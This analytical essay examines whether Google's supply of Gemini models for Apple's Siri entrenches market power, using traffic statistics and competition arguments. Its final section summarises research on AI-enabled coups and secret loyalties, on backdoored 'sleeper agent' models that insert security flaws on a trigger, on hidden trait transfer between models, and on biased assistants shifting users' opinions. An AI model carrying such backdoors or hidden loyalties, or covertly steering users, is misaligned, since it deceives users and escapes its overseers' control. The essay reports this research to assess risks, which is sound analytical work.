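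Evidence that one of Google's businesses helped it win another would best support adding them together, as Musk did. The day after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported such a theory from Hamza Mudassir, who runs an AI startup and teaches at the University of Cambridge. He suggested that because Google owns its cloud, it could give Apple guarantees about privacy and intellectual property that OpenAI and Anthropic perhaps could not match. If so, a company that makes only models was at a disadvantage even if its models were as good as Google's. Apple has since put its most demanding model in Google's data centers, which fits the theory, but neither company has confirmed it. The theory does not include Android or Chrome as reasons Google won the contract.

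Ties between the layers have grown since the FTC's study. Anthropic has committed $200 billion to Google's cloud services and chips, so Google will earn money as Anthropic grows, even though the two companies competed for Apple's business.

### The case that Musk was right

In his column for *The Independent*, Moore agreed with Musk's conclusion but mocked him as a stopped clock that is right twice a day. He argued that Musk's investment in Grok does not weaken the point, and that governments have failed to control large technology companies partly for political reasons. He wrote that the United States often treats the EU's attempts to enforce its rules as an attack on American companies. Moore hoped that Musk's complaint would push American policymakers to act.

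Moore also complicates his case by conceding that TikTok grew into a serious competitor to YouTube, even though video sharing favors whichever service is already largest. His column is a reasonable argument for investigating Google's whole business, but he says little about how supplying Apple would strengthen the parts he lists, such as maps, advertising and video.

According to MediaLaws' *Out with Competition, Why AI Downstream Markets Will Mirror Search Dominance*, Google will reach Apple's users, learn from their behavior and improve Gemini. Apple will receive the improvements automatically and have little reason to develop something different. The two companies would then stop competing in foundation models, so a deal without an exclusivity clause could close the market almost as firmly as an exclusive one.

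The weakest part of this loop is the user data it needs. Fortune reported that Apple does not let partners train on its users' data, and Apple's published terms for Siri AI contain much the same restriction. MediaLaws also suggests that the deal would double the number of people Google reaches, but on Statcounter's worldwide figures, adding every iPhone to every Android phone would increase the total by about 46%. The new Siri runs on only some iPhones, and many iPhone owners were already using Google's search engine.

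The point about Apple is stronger because, before the deal, Apple was a possible future competitor in large models, with enough money to become a serious one. If it now does less of its own work on models, the market loses a potential rival without any company closing or changing hands. Apple says it has increased its own training, so this has apparently not happened yet. The MediaLaws analysis accepts that a monopolization claim against either Apple or Google would fail because neither dominates foundation models.

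Ten Eyck's *Did the DOJ already destroy Google's AI Advantage?* makes the argument closest to Musk's. She writes that, between Android and the iPhone, Gemini "now touches nearly the entire mobile market". This is the reasoning behind the index of 9,980. "Touches" is accurate for phones that run the new Siri, but it covers both Google's own assistant on Android and one component of Apple's assistant. Ten Eyck treats the two as similar partly because she assumes Google gets data from Siri, but Apple's terms rule that out.

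### How much a phone platform helps

ChatGPT's lead suggests that owning a phone platform does not decide who wins in AI. OpenAI had no operating system or widely used browser when ChatGPT became popular, and ChatGPT was already the best-known chatbot when it was added to Siri. Google has Android and Chrome, yet ChatGPT's website had 2.3 times as many visits as Gemini's in October. Claude, which has no phone platform either, had 536% growth in visits in a year and was only 33 million visits a month behind Gemini in the United States.

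Promoting a chatbot in a large product has not guaranteed success. Microsoft puts Copilot in Windows, but Copilot had 0.7% of web visits worldwide. Momentic warns that this figure excludes most of Copilot's use, which takes place inside Microsoft's other products. Musk's company has X, but Grok's visits have dropped by more than a third since March.

The mix of phones in a country also seems only loosely related to which chatbots people use there. Android has 93.7% of phone traffic in India, but Gemini had only 20.2% of chatbot visits there in September. In Japan, where the iPhone has 61.4% of phone traffic, Gemini had 35.5%. Spain and Australia fit better with the idea that Android helps Gemini. Gemini's share was 29.7% in Spain, where most people have Android phones, and 12.5% in Australia, where most have iPhones. Language, price and local advertising could also explain these differences,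 and the web visit figures don't include use of Gemini through Android itself.

Gemini's growth is the strongest evidence that distribution matters. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) shows ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites falling from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026, while Gemini's rose from under 9% to more than 27%. Similarweb attributes Gemini's rise to Google's existing products, such as Search, Android and Workspace. Meta AI's app audience grew almost as quickly as Claude's, even though Meta mostly offers the assistant to people already using its other apps.

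Similarweb also compared two AI features in Google Search. AI Overviews appear automatically above ordinary results, and their use kept growing. Use of AI Mode, which people have to choose, grew quickly at first and then leveled off. This fits the search experiment on Bing and Google, and suggests that a good Siri could take many simple questions away from other chatbots, mainly to Apple's benefit.

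Gemini's advantage may be limited even where Google controls the product. Its app grew the slowest of ChatGPT's challengers in the United States over the same year, and its share of web visits has fallen every month since June. Built-in distribution seems to help a chatbot catch up, but it hasn't stopped people from choosing another one.

OpenAI and Meta also offer personal agents, which carry out tasks for people who sign up directly. An agent that works through a person's email and shopping accounts needs less access to the phone than an assistant that has to read the phone's screen. Siri keeps an advantage for tasks that involve text messages, photos or several apps on the phone. The more tasks agents can do through online accounts, the less it matters which assistant the side button opens.

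Competition to supply models is stronger than competition to supply phones. Apple could consider Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Google. Amazon's cloud service offers models from several companies, and Meta has released models that other developers can run themselves. Prices have continued to fall. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, it charged $0.10 per million input tokens (words or parts of words).

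Apple wanted help with the hardest work, for which a cheap model meant for simple tasks can't replace the best one. Only a few companies can provide that help. But a buyer with even three serious bidders is in a much better position than Apple was in search, where it saw no acceptable alternative to Google. For now, this makes it hard for Google to use the Siri contract to control the supply of models.

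### What a hidden supplier could influence

The social and political version of Musk's worry doesn't depend on market shares in the same way. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought examined an extreme form of it in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other workers, who can refuse. If AI systems replace those workers, a small group may no longer need anyone else's consent.

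Davidson and his coauthors describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders themselves. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that others trust. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade or attack.

Supplying Siri adds little to the first or third danger. A phone assistant does not replace an army or a civil service, and Google would have its most capable models whether or not Apple paid for some of their technology. Secret loyalties are more relevant, because Apple's models learned from Gemini.

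Two experiments suggest that such a problem could be hard to detect. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model favor owls and had it produce lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favor owls, although the lists did not mention them. The preference generally transferred only when both models started from the same base model or closely matched ones.

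The second result makes it more important to know whether Apple started with a copy of Gemini or a model of its own, which Apple has not said. Hidden traits could pass more easily to a copy of Gemini trained on Gemini's answers. They probably could not pass to Apple's own model this way, although it could still pick up a bias that is visible in the answers. There is no evidence that Google has put a hidden loyalty into any model, and it would risk losing its largest customers if someone discovered one.

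An ordinary bias is more likely than a plot, and it could still have some effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. Those people were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers to a later survey shifted the same way. An assistant can therefore influence people without giving them orders or hiding information, though the experiment covered one topic and one short task, so it doesn't show how long such effects last.

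Google could influence Siri in this way only through what it gives Apple before the models reach users. It might train Gemini to treat some sources as more reliable than others, or to take a certain tone on a political question, and traces of this could survive Apple's own training. Google cannot read a particular voter's questions and adjust the answers. To change Siri's behavior before an election, it would have to build the change into technology that Apple had not yet received and get it past Apple's testers.

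The same limits apply to commercial influence. Google would benefit if Siri, when booking a restaurant, preferred Google Maps and businesses that advertise with Google. But Apple decides which apps and actions Siri can use, and it has its own map service to promote. A preference that came from Gemini would matter only where Apple leaves the choice to the model. If Apple noticed the preference, it could correct it with an instruction or further training.

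Apple has far more power than Google to shape what iPhone owners read and do, because it controls how Siri behaves, even after release. It could favor its own services in every answer without asking Google. Someone who fears one company having that influence over millions of people has more reason to watch Apple's decisions about Siri than the contract for its models. Google makes the same kind of decisions for its own assistant on Android phones, and could do so before the Gemini deal.
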